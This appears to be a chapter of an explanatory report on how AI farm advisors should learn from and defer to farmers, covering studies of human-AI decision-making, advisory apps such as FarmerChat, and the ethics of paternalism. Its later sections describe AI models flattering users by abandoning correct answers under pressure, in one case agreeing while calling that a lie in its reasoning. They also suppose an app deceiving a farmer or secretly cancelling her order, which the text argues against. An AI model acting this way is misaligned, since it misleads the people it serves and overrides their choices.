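All these methods need a record of outcomes. Skipping the record and going with whoever says they are surer, the advisor or the farmer, can backfire even if both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

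Here is an invented case with 100 fields.

| Advisor's chance of a flood | Farmer's chance of a flood | Fields | Fields that flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both are calibrated, and either alone would predict 70 fields correctly. When they disagree, the one who says 80 percent is more confident, so the rule predicts a flood. It is wrong all 20 times and gets only 60 fields right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60 percent in those cases, so it makes the same 20 errors. Someone who had seen the table would predict a flood only when both did, and would get 80 fields right.

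Peng and colleagues show that every fixed rule for turning such probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Calibration alone therefore can't guarantee that combining judgements will succeed, though this doesn't mean that it usually fails. The advisor also needs either independent errors or data on how the two sets of errors are correlated. The planting-date formula avoids the problem because it includes the correlation.

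The one exception is when a calibrated person is completely certain, because she is then always right and it is safe to follow her. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party normally decide and having the other step in only for obvious mistakes. If a farmer says that the field is under water now, the advisor should defer to her, whatever its record.

### When a person and an AI system do better together

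Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone, which they call synergy. They assume that when the two agree, the final decision follows their shared judgement. Synergy then occurs exactly when, in cases where the two disagree, decisions that side with the person are right more often than wrong, and so are decisions that side with the AI system.

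They checked this in data from seven clinical studies, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. Synergy appeared in three of them. In one of these three, which used video clips of growths in the bowel, the doctors alone were right 77 percent of the time, the AI system alone 73 percent, and the doctors' final decisions 80 percent. When the doctors disagreed with the AI system and kept their own diagnosis, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

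With knee scans, the AI system was right 80 percent of the time, the doctors 76 percent and the final decisions 77 percent. Doctors who stuck to their view when the AI system disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

In all four studies without synergy, the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors deferred to it too little. Doctors who began with a wrong answer kept it against correct advice 66 percent of the time, while those who began with the right answer gave it up for the AI system's wrong one only 14 percent of the time. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the lack of synergy with a more accurate AI system a "dominance trap" and suggest instead that a strong system discourages people from correcting it. The more accurate an AI system is, the more often it is right when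 it and a person disagree, so the person has to become choosier about overriding it.

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI system, and doctors might treat a real one differently. The two conditions are still easy to turn into two running totals. Similarly, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how often an AI system drops a right answer the person already had and how often it fails to supply one she missed. The method adjusts each time the correct answer becomes known, which could be daily in a clinic but might be once a season on a farm.

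### What people knew that the algorithm didn't

Two field studies give some idea of what professionals add when they have an algorithm's help but are free to act on other grounds. Neither recorded overrides in the strict sense. In one, the researchers did not have the algorithm's past scores, and in the other, the algorithm gave a risk score but no recommendation.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines college advising at Georgia State University. In 2016, a trial there randomly assigned 1,037 new students either to ordinary advisors or to a small team with an early-warning system and lighter caseloads. After four years, the team's students had grades 0.16 points higher on average, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 percent higher.

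The researchers wanted to know whether the advisors had used information that wasn't in the students' files. They paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly identical, then tested whether the advisors' actions predicted students' outcomes more accurately than the same actions randomly swapped within pairs. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed the test, including correcting a student's timetable and warning about slow progress towards a degree. These five made up 67 percent of the advisors' actions.

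The advisors' notes make it plausible that they knew things about students that weren't in the files. One advisor planned a timetable of nearby classrooms for a student whose health made walking difficult. The advisors also didn't simply do what students asked. An advisor agreed to let a student who felt uncomfortable in a mathematics course take it in the summer instead, because the student had already taken two summer classes. But when another student just wanted a break from the subject, the advisor pushed for taking it anyway.

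The 67 percent is best read as an upper limit. It includes every action of the five kinds, even routine ones. Students who come in to plan next term's timetable probably mean to stay enrolled, whatever the advisor says. Because the researchers matched students on their records at enrolment, the advisors may sometimes have been reacting to later grades, which an algorithm could also have used. Some of what the advisors knew, such as credits earned elsewhere, was only temporarily missing from the computer.

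Child protection provides a stronger test. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a Colorado county where small teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would end up in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the service and did not use the new allegation.

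Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and the evidence for that is a little stronger.

The teams got this result by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and with it they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Among children with the top score whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group without the tool later suffered far more harm than those in the group with it.

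The workers had information that the score left out, because they had heard the allegation. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which the law required workers to investigate. A family with a long history might get a 20 because of a call about something that wasn't abuse. Among the highest-scoring children, 30 percent had already been investigated in the past year, so another visit might have achieved little. When teams could see the score, their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the new report.

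They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the workers with the tool did slightly better than this rule would have, whatever realistic benefit an investigation was assumed to have, but the difference could be due to chance. The county had deliberately limited the information the tool used, and the workers might have had less to add if it could have read the allegation.

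So the departures in both studies seem to have been based on information the algorithm lacked, though neither study can show that any particular departure was right. An AI farm advisor could learn more by asking a farmer for her reason whenever she rejects its advice, then recording how the crop turns out. "The bridge is out, so I can't get the seed" should get much more weight than "the forecast feels wrong."

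### When there is no record, try it on a strip

Often a farmer and an advisor disagree about something that neither has a record on. They may be able to settle it with a small trial on part of the field.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer has two acres of maize and an advisor recommends a variety she has never grown. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance it is better on her land. Switching would gain her $30 an acre each season if it is better and lose her $30 an acre if it isn't. On those odds she should keep her usual variety. But she could first plant a strip of each, side by side. Uneven soil and luck can affect the result, so suppose the better variety wins three times out of four.

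If the new variety wins, the chance that it really is better rises from 40 to 67 percent, and she should switch. The trial is worth its cost if

acres × later seasons × [*pq* × gain − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) × loss] > cost of the trial,

where *p* is the chance that the advisor is right, *q* is the chance that the trial picks the better option, and the gain and loss are per acre per season. The first part in the brackets is what she gains by switching when she should, and the second is what she loses when the trial misleads her. Here the bracket comes to $4.50. Over two acres and four later seasons that is $36, so a trial that costs her $12 in seed, effort and risk to the crop is a good buy. If she were giving up the land after one more season, it would be worth only $9, and she shouldn't bother.

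If the trial picked the better variety only 60 percent of the time, the bracket would be zero. Even a win for the new variety would only raise its chances to 50 percent, so no result would give her a reason to switch. She and the advisor should agree before planting on what result would change their minds, and if they can't name one, they can skip the trial.

With four pairs of strips, the trial would identify the better variety about nine times in ten, which roughly doubles its value to $74. This assumes that the pairs' errors are independent. The pairs differ in soil but share the season's weather, so a freak dry spell could skew all four results. It would be better to plant strips on four farms in different places, or to run the trial for a second season if the decision can wait.

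A trial on a strip of land can't settle every disagreement. In Bali, neighbouring fields share pests, so a single strip can't settle the disagreement over planting dates. A trial in a dry year can't show which variety survives a flood, and when caterpillars are already eating the maize, there isn't time to wait for results at harvest. In these cases the advisor has to guess roughly how much weight each judgement should get, and consider who should make the decision when the weights are only a guess.

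The advisor may also value the answer more than the farmer does. If 500 nearby farms have similar soil, a trial that isn't worth $12 to her could be worth thousands of dollars to them. The advisor should then offer to pay for the trial and cover any losses she has if the strip fails.

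## Do AI farm advisors now in use learn from farmers?

An advisor can weigh a farmer's judgement only if it has a way to receive it. The AI farm advisors now in use learn how farmers speak and what they ask about, but much less of what farmers know. The best documented is FarmerChat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green that answers questions by text, voice or photograph. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), it had over 1 million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil in February 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many still use it.

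FarmerChat was also one of five pilots in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a $4 million programme that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, describe the other four. Mshauri answers Kenyan farmers on WhatsApp. A service from the company Viamo works on basic phones, and in Kenya it hangs up and calls the farmer back to save her airtime. In Bihar, dynAg gives advice on crops such as rice, onions and mushrooms in Hindi and three other languages. Tech4Her mainly serves women farmers and extension agents. According to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*, the programme reached more than 40,000 farmers.

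### From a spoken question to an answer

The five systems work in much the same way. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an imaginary caller in Embu County, Kenya. She grows beans, the rain is late, and she asks in Swahili when to plant. One program turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The system works out that the question is about beans and needs a weather forecast, which it requests from an outside provider. A language model then searches an approved library for planting advice that fits the forecast, and writes a reply. The system translates the reply into Swahili and reads it to her five to eight seconds after she asked.

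Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model retrieves relevant passages before it answers instead of relying on its training. Most of the pilots used dozens of sources, and some used more than 100. These were mainly manuals and guidelines from research institutes, governments and international organisations, and staff had to check them for errors and outdated advice. IFPRI's *Generative AI for Agriculture (GAIA)* project has tested research from CGIAR and CABI, another agricultural research organisation, as material for FarmerChat.

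The library lets developers trace a bad answer to its source, although the model can still pick the wrong passage or make something up. The library also excludes most of what farmers have worked out for themselves. Mat Isa's method of protecting a mango tree with black ants would enter the library only if somebody had published it and a reviewer had approved it.

The caller in Embu may know how her field drains and whether she could afford to replant. The system gives her a planting date without prompting her for this information, which an extension officer might well have asked for.

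| Point in the process | What a farmer could contribute | Does it get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Local words and pronunciation | Yes, through recordings of farmers |
| Choice of topics | Which questions matter | Yes, because experts start with the most common ones |
| Facts about the farm | Soil, sowing date, earlier crops, savings | Partly, through stored details, photographs and location |
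| Library | Methods that work locally | Rarely, because most sources are official manuals |
| Conversation | Answers to the advisor's questions | Seldom, unless she volunteers the facts |
| Rating | Whether the advice suited her | Partly, through scores and comments |

Farmers have contributed to AI advisors mainly by helping them recognise speech. Digital Green and its partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers to build a speech recognition model for Gikuyu, a major Kenyan language. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) found that local terms were key to developing an Indian voice service. But even if a system recognises every word a farmer uses for a pest, its information about that pest still comes only from manuals.

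Farmers also influence which questions the experts answer. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) explains how Digital Green groups similar questions from FarmerChat. Experts give priority to the 20 percent or so of question types that make up about 70 percent of the volume. Some farmers' methods may reach the model through transcripts of farming videos, which are also used to train it. Otherwise, experts supply the answers to farmers' questions. This is a little surprising, because Digital Green believes that "the best information for a farmer comes from another farmer".

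Several pilots rely on weather services and soil maps for facts about the farm. A map shows what soil is likely in the area, but not that the bottom of one field stays wet. The dynAg team stores farm details and reports that personalised recommendations made farmers engage differently with the service, though it gives no figures.

The pilots could learn much more by asking farmers questions. Collis and colleagues list "the ability to ask questions back to the user" among the improvements they hope for from future models. The follow-up questions that FarmerChat suggests seem to be for the farmer to ask the app. Slow replies also make conversation difficult. One pilot cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to almost ten seconds, so asking a caller four questions before answering could still add 40 seconds of silence.

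FarmerChat users can give an answer a thumbs up or down, or a star rating with a comment. These ratings help catch replies that are incomplete or off topic. But a farmer who rates planting advice on the day she gets it won't see whether it worked until the harvest, months later.

High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, studied FarmerChat as a way of learning. They found that it improves access to advice and makes it more personal, but "still leans towards individualised, one-way communication". They recommend building it into social groups that farmers already trust and giving farmers ways to feed back what they learn. For example, a field school could compare the app's advice with what its members counted in the field that morning. Jones-Garcia and colleagues warn that many such tools are built on the assumption that farmers simply lack knowledge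 and outsiders can supply it. A developer who believes that has little reason to build a way for the tool to learn from farmers.

### Does tailored advice work better?

The best evidence on tailoring comes from a trial in which people, not AI systems, wrote the advice. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) describes the trial, which covered about 3,200 farmers in 257 villages in Kenya and the Indian state of Haryana over three growing seasons in 2022 and 2023. In a random half of the villages, agronomists wrote advice every two weeks based on smartphone pictures of farmers' crops and any questions the farmers had sent. Farmers in the other villages received standard messages timed by their sowing date, such as a reminder to irrigate.

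Tailoring had no clear effect on what farmers knew, which practices they used, or how much of their crop they lost. Average yields were about 2 percent lower in the villages with tailored advice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.5 percent lower to 1.8 percent higher. In the villages with standard messages, 44 percent of farmers thought the advice fitted their crop's needs, and the share was practically the same in the villages with tailored advice.

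Many of the tailored messages contained nothing specific to the farm. In India, 46 percent of them gave no advice, only a remark such as "your crop is doing well", and less than 2 percent addressed a problem that an agronomist had seen in the pictures. The Indian half of the trial therefore barely tested tailored advice.

Kenya provides a fairer test because 61 percent of the tailored messages there addressed a specific problem. Yields were no better, but the estimate is much less precise, with an interval from 19 percent lower to 12 percent higher, so a worthwhile gain is still possible. Kenyan farmers who got tailored advice also spent about a quarter less on pesticides, which would make sense if agronomists had told them their crops were healthy. But the study measured so many outcomes that this result could easily be chance.

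Another problem is that many farmers apparently never took in the messages. In the Kenyan villages that got standard advice, records show that 80 percent of farmers received at least one message, but only 26 percent said they had. In India, 75 percent said they had received one, but the records show that only 44 percent did. Some farmers there may have been thinking of messages from another service.

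Ceballos and colleagues conclude that developers should work on getting farmers to read and understand advice before spending more on personalising it. They found that farmers who read their messages knew more than similar farmers who didn't, whether or not the messages were tailored. This comparison was not randomised, so the difference may be partly because keen farmers both read more and know more.

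An advisor may still have something to learn from farmers. The agronomists worked mainly from pictures, which don't show how much fertilizer is already in the soil or how much money the household has. But the trial gives developers a reason to check how often a farm's details change the recommendation. Tailoring adds nothing if two farmers would get the same advice anyway, as was probably the case most of the time in India.

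### The FarmerChat trial in Nakuru

A randomised trial of FarmerChat is under way in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), registered in October 2025, sets out the design. The trial covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages, divided into four groups of 150 villages. In one group, staff help farmers install FarmerChat and advise them on how to ask it questions. A second group watches a short video of a local farmer, meant to raise people's ambitions and encourage them to consider new methods. A third group gets both, and the fourth gets neither.

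The researchers will measure whether farmers learn and adopt better practices and become more able to make their own decisions. They will also measure yields, income and food security. The registry lists no results, and final results can't be available yet because farmers are due to keep using the app until 31 December 2026 and the trial ends in March 2027. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes another impact study in Kenya, of a WhatsApp advisor that also puts farmers in touch with local service providers.

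The Nakuru trial should show whether having FarmerChat is better than not having it. It won't show whether FarmerChat would do better if it learned more from farmers, because every farmer who gets the app gets the same version. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the current app with one that asks about the farm before it answers.

### Which mistakes would a stronger model fix?

Until the trial's results are published, most of the evidence on quality comes from tests of the answers. FarmerChat uses a version of GPT-4o Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, with extra training on farming. Singh and colleagues at Digital Green tested this approach on about 1,200 questions from Bihar. They broke each expert's answer into separate facts, such as a dose or a date, and counted how many the model's answer included. They also counted how many of the model's facts appeared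 in the expert's answer.

| Model | Expert's facts that the model included, % | Model's facts that the expert also gave, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on 12,000 expert-checked answers | 50.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without extra training | 42.1 | 56.2 |

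An expert's answer contained about nine facts on average, so the ordinary GPT-4o Mini gave two or three of them and the version trained on expert-checked answers gave four or five. All the models in the table date from 2024, and the test included none from 2026, so we can't infer much from these figures about what the best models can do now. The figures also aren't error rates, because a fact that the expert left out may still be true, and a short answer may leave out facts without being wrong.

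Collis and colleagues got a more favorable result. Agronomists in Kenya and India rated several language models' answers to farming questions very highly, with no significant difference between models. But the agronomists had trouble writing questions with only one right answer, because the answer often depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertilizer the farmer had already used, or what she could afford.

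A stronger model would probably fix many of the mistakes in the pilots. In Hindi, for example, the speech software could confuse "mushroom" with a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes and search for the wrong thing. The first version of Tech4Her, from February 2024, identified pests and diseases with 70 percent accuracy using Llama 2, a model from 2023. A stronger model should also leave out fewer of the facts in an expert's answer.

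If only the farmer knows a fact, no model can work it out from a short question. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the version of GPT-4o Mini with extra training did worst on questions about when to harvest, which they attributed to the answer depending on the variety, the weather and the market. The ranking is uncertain because the test had only about 11 questions for each combination of crop and topic, but the explanation is plausible. A more capable model could know exactly how tomatoes ripen without knowing which day the buyer's truck comes.

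One piece of advice from a Pakistani pilot showed both kinds of failure. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) connected soil sensors to a WhatsApp advisor and tried it with five people on two farms. When the sensors showed that the soil under a spinach crop was very acidic, the system suggested lime or neem oil to correct it. Lime reduces acidity, but neem oil is a pesticide and doesn't. The worker who got the advice told the researchers it was "solid and correct", though he couldn't afford the treatment. A better model should avoid the mistake about neem oil, but it would still lack information about what he could afford.

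In a separate test, the same system answered over 90 percent of 99 made-up questions correctly. Four AI models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked the answers, and no agronomist checked them. Ali and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the answers. The sensors give this system facts that most farm advisors lack, but one of the farm managers pointed out that someone still has to tell it the crop's growth stage. Any farmer could supply a sowing date, which would be enough for a fair estimate.

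A stronger model could help with this kind of failure too, if it noticed what was missing and asked. But developers may be training models to give exact answers without asking. Singh and colleagues count it as an improvement when a model replaces "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an exact dose and date. An exact dose is easier to follow, but farmers in Busia who followed the Kenyan government's exact advice would have lost money at local prices. A model could match the experts' answers perfectly and pass on the same mistake. It would do better to ask about prices and the farmer's budget before naming a dose.

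Learning from farmers will matter more if AI advisors start to act for them. Digital Green plans to have FarmerChat compare fertilizer prices and arrange the purchase. Today, an app that doesn't know a farmer's budget can only give her advice she can't use, but an app that places orders could spend money she needs for school fees.

Developers may also be testing for the wrong thing. IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) challenges common assumptions about how farmers use apps. As its title indicates, farmers value digital advice more for helping them sell than for helping them grow more. An app could score well on every question about pests and fertilizer and still be little help to a farmer who mainly wants a better price.

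### What farmers think of the apps

Farmers who use these services generally like them. In July and August 2025 the research company 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users, picked at random from a list Digital Green supplied. Its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports that 67 percent were very likely to recommend the app and 4 percent were unlikely to. Nearly all said that it had improved their farming, and 78 percent said their season had been much better.

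The survey can't show that FarmerChat caused the better season, because it had no comparison group and good rain would have helped everyone. People who disliked the app may also have been less willing to take the call. The users were far from typical, since 51 percent had been to university or a polytechnic and 72 percent were men. A poor farmer who can't read might have a very different experience.

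Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem if the two groups already differed. Collis and colleagues cite a report that farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, another AI advisor, had 1.4 to 1.9 times the yields of farmers who didn't. The users may well have had more money for fertilizer or taken more interest in their crops. Early reports on Indonesia's field schools had the same weakness.

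Satisfaction is also weak evidence that advice is right, as the spinach grower's praise for neem oil shows. Surveys are more useful for finding out why farmers don't follow advice. 60 Decibels also interviewed more than 800 users of the AIEP pilots. Of those who hadn't applied the advice, half said they couldn't get the inputs or didn't have the money. So the problem in Pethe's story, where an app recommends a spray the farmer can't afford, seems to be common among real users.

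The most informative part of the FarmerChat survey compared what farmers did with what the app had told them. Two-thirds of those who remembered their last question said they had acted on the answer. When 60 Decibels checked their accounts against the app's records, only 49 percent of the actions even partly matched the advice. Some farmers may have misremembered or misunderstood it, and others may have changed it to suit their fields. The interviewers couldn't ask which, because they had seen the farmers' questions but not the app's replies. FarmerChat records both, so it could ask each farmer a week later what she did and why.

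## What should the advisor do when it is sure the person is wrong?

A farmer might explain why she ignored an app's advice, and the app might still be sure she was wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on preventing AI from causing human extinction, defines deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the AI system believes it understands better what is right or what those people will later prefer.

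In one example, a patient named Allan is confined to bed but alert. His doctor, Betty, is confident that an anaesthetic would help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him first, even though she expects him to refuse. She may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

Critch and Krueger also warn that too much deference could be catastrophic. If an AI system that ran a city's power grid shut it down because one person told it to, many people might suffer or die. Allan's bad night mostly affects him, but shutting down the grid would affect everyone in the city.

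### Why leave the choice to someone who is wrong?

If Allan is wrong, he lies awake and his doctor doesn't. It seems unfair for someone who risks nothing to decide what another person should risk, even if she would decide better.

Whether a person is wrong can also depend on her aims. Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A "weak" paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they prefer safety to convenience. Only a "strong" paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair. Likewise, an advisor can correct a farmer who thinks her wet field is dry, but a farmer who grows low-yielding maize because her family likes the taste has not made a mistake. The advisor may have to ask about a farmer's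 aims before it can tell whether she is mistaken.

Consent may also matter in itself. On Kantian views, overriding an adult's decision fails to respect her as someone who can reason for herself. The encyclopedia counts lying as a form of interference, along with force. This matters for an app, which can't seize a farmer's insecticide but could falsely tell her that the shop had run out. Even if the lie left her better off, she might still have good reason to complain.

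These reasons differ in strength. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in John Stuart Mill's work. One is that interference tends to have bad consequences, which supports only a presumption against it. The other is that choosing for oneself has value whatever the result. Dworkin thinks even this second argument allows some paternalism. Mill, for instance, would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom to make any later choice.

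The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by using your own judgement. Getting the decision right must also matter more than making it yourself.

Both conditions probably hold for how much water to mix with a pesticide. The farmer wants a dose that works and doesn't poison her, and she has little reason to work it out alone. They probably don't both hold for whether to give up farming and rent out her land. An advisor might predict her income better than she can, but how she lives is for her to decide. The reasons also have to be hers, so an advisor that knows only how to raise yields doesn't have that authority when she wants something else.

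Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the fact that someone would do better by obeying is the wrong kind of reason to give another person authority over them. This seems right for advisors. A farmer who ignores good advice may be foolish, but she hasn't failed in a duty to the advisor. Raz's conditions are still useful for judging when it is sensible for her to follow advice without checking it, but meeting them doesn't entitle the advisor to enforce it.

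### Who gets hurt if she is wrong?

Suppose a farmer with savings wants to spend $100 on a fertilizer that the advisor is sure won't pay for itself. She has heard the advisor's reasons and still wants to try it. The money is hers, and she may think satisfying her curiosity is worth $100. The advisor should tell her what it expects and, if she asks, place the order.

Another farmer wants to plant her last bag of seed today, and the advisor is sure that a dry spell will kill it. Her children, who haven't agreed to the risk, may go hungry. She and the advisor both want the children fed and disagree only about how to do it. The advisor should press harder than it did about the fertilizer. It should say plainly that the family could run out of food, ask what they would live on, and suggest planting half the seed. But the children's hunger is a weaker reason to block her, because they would also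 go hungry if the advisor stopped her and she was right about the rain.

The risk of hunger may also be why she disagrees, so the advisor should compare the worst seasons as well as the average ones before deciding that she is wrong.

A third farmer wants to spray at midday, when her neighbour's bees are among her flowering beans. The reasons for deferring mostly don't apply here, because the neighbour would bear the loss and hasn't consented. Stopping her wouldn't be paternalism, since the purpose would be to protect someone else. The advisor can refuse to help her spray at midday, explain why, and suggest waiting until the bees have gone back to their hive.

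Even when the advisor refuses to help, it shouldn't take control, for example by secretly cancelling an order the farmer has already placed. It has heard only her side, whereas a village committee could hear from both neighbours. Almost everything a farmer does affects the people next door, so the size of the harm matters too. Letting her weeds go to seed is hardly a reason to stop advising her. But if her spray is about to drift into a well that people drink from, the advisor should make sure they get a warning, whether or not she agrees.

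### When local people disagree

Sometimes the advisor can't defer to one local person without overriding another. Suppose a couple has harvested 20 bags of maize. The husband wants to sell them all now to pay off a debt. The wife wants to keep 12 bags to feed the family until the next harvest. The app account is in his name, so an advisor that obeys the account holder will sell food that she has refused to sell.

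Part of their disagreement may be about facts. He may expect the price of maize to stay the same, while she remembers that it doubled before the last harvest. The advisor can look up past prices and show them to both people. It should also hear from each of them alone, since she may not contradict him in front of others. The advisor does not know better than they do whether the debt or the food store should come first.

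Waiting until the couple agree favours the wife, because she wants to keep the grain in the store. Both are willing to sell at least eight bags, so the advisor could suggest selling those today. They can sell more next week, but might have to pay a much higher price to buy any back. If the lender won't wait, even this compromise favours the wife, and the advisor should say so.

Villages often have their own ways of settling such disputes, such as the yearly temple meetings in Bali. An advisor should usually respect the result, even though this overrides the minority. But it should also find out who was allowed to take part. When villagers in Zimbabwe picked their relatives and friends for a field school, deferring to them would have meant leaving out their poorer neighbours.

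### Deferring without agreeing

An advisor can leave a decision to a farmer without telling her that she is right. An advisor that says "I expect this fertilizer to lose you about $40, but I've ordered it" is deferring to her. Saying "Good choice" instead would be sycophancy, which means changing a stated belief to please someone. She would then have to decide without the advisor's real view, even though the praise may sound more respectful. If she points out something the advisor missed and it changes its mind, it is learning rather than deferring on the decision or being sycophantic.

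Recent models resist a single false claim fairly well. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a confident wrong answer from a supposed expert. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer 4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at most 11 percent of the time. The older GPT-4 adopted it 80 percent of the time.

People can object more than once, though. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a stubborn user with a mistaken belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The user made a new argument in each message for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each tested model gave in on 100 such questions. The last column covers only the cases where a model gave in and its reasoning was available to check.

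| Model | Gave in within 5 turns, % | Gave in within 25 turns, % | Correct fact still in its reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | not available |

These figures include the two to eight questions that each model got wrong at the start. Few farmers would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably the better guide. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for appeals to logic, which in this test were mostly fallacies. A farmer frightened of losing her crop might therefore get worse information than a calm one.

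In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning but agreed anyway, which looks like an attempt to please. But in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that a user's false belief influenced models about as much when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer. They think models give too much weight to claims in the conversation, whoever makes them. Both explanations could be right, since the study didn't test long arguments.

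Their explanation suggests that making a model less sycophantic could also make it worse at learning. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer the user suggested 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. In half of these cases the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 often kept a wrong answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise reports that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often made them less responsive to real evidence. A developer who tests only whether a farm advisor resists pressure might end up with one that ignores a farmer's caterpillar count.

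An objection without evidence can still be useful if it makes a model check its work. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers. Whether such changes help depends on the model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and usually reached the right answer. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, mostly without showing new working.

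Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when such a challenge helps. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the user doubted every answer, it corrected 43 percent of its 340 wrong answers, or about 147, and abandoned 14 percent of its right ones, or about 90. It therefore gained about 57 correct answers. In general, doubt improves accuracy if the share of answers that were right to begin with is below

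*c* / (*c* + *k*),

where *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers that it abandons. Here that is 76 percent, so a model that started out more accurate than this, with the same *c* and *k*, would lose accuracy. The gain also disappeared when Lee cut the model's replies off after 96 tokens, roughly 70 words. An advisor should therefore have room to rework its answer when a farmer objects. It should also ask what she has seen, because a reason is much better evidence than a doubt.

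### How to disagree

The farmer in the earlier example has found caterpillars on one maize plant in twenty and wants to spray today. The advisor has asked for her reasons and still thinks that spraying would waste $12. It should tell her so, explain that damage at this level would probably cost her less than the spray, and say how sure it is.

The farmer's own records may convince her more than a general rule would. The advisor might point out that she sprayed in four earlier seasons when few plants had caterpillars, and harvested no more than her sister, who has similar land and didn't spray. Seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida began to change their methods after researchers showed them results from their own plots. The farmer can also tell the advisor if the comparison is unfair, for example because her sister's soil is better.

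*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies a system that shows people a few facts about a case instead of recommending an action. People can check the facts and combine them with their own information and preferences. The most useful facts are often the surprising ones, since people can guess the ordinary ones.

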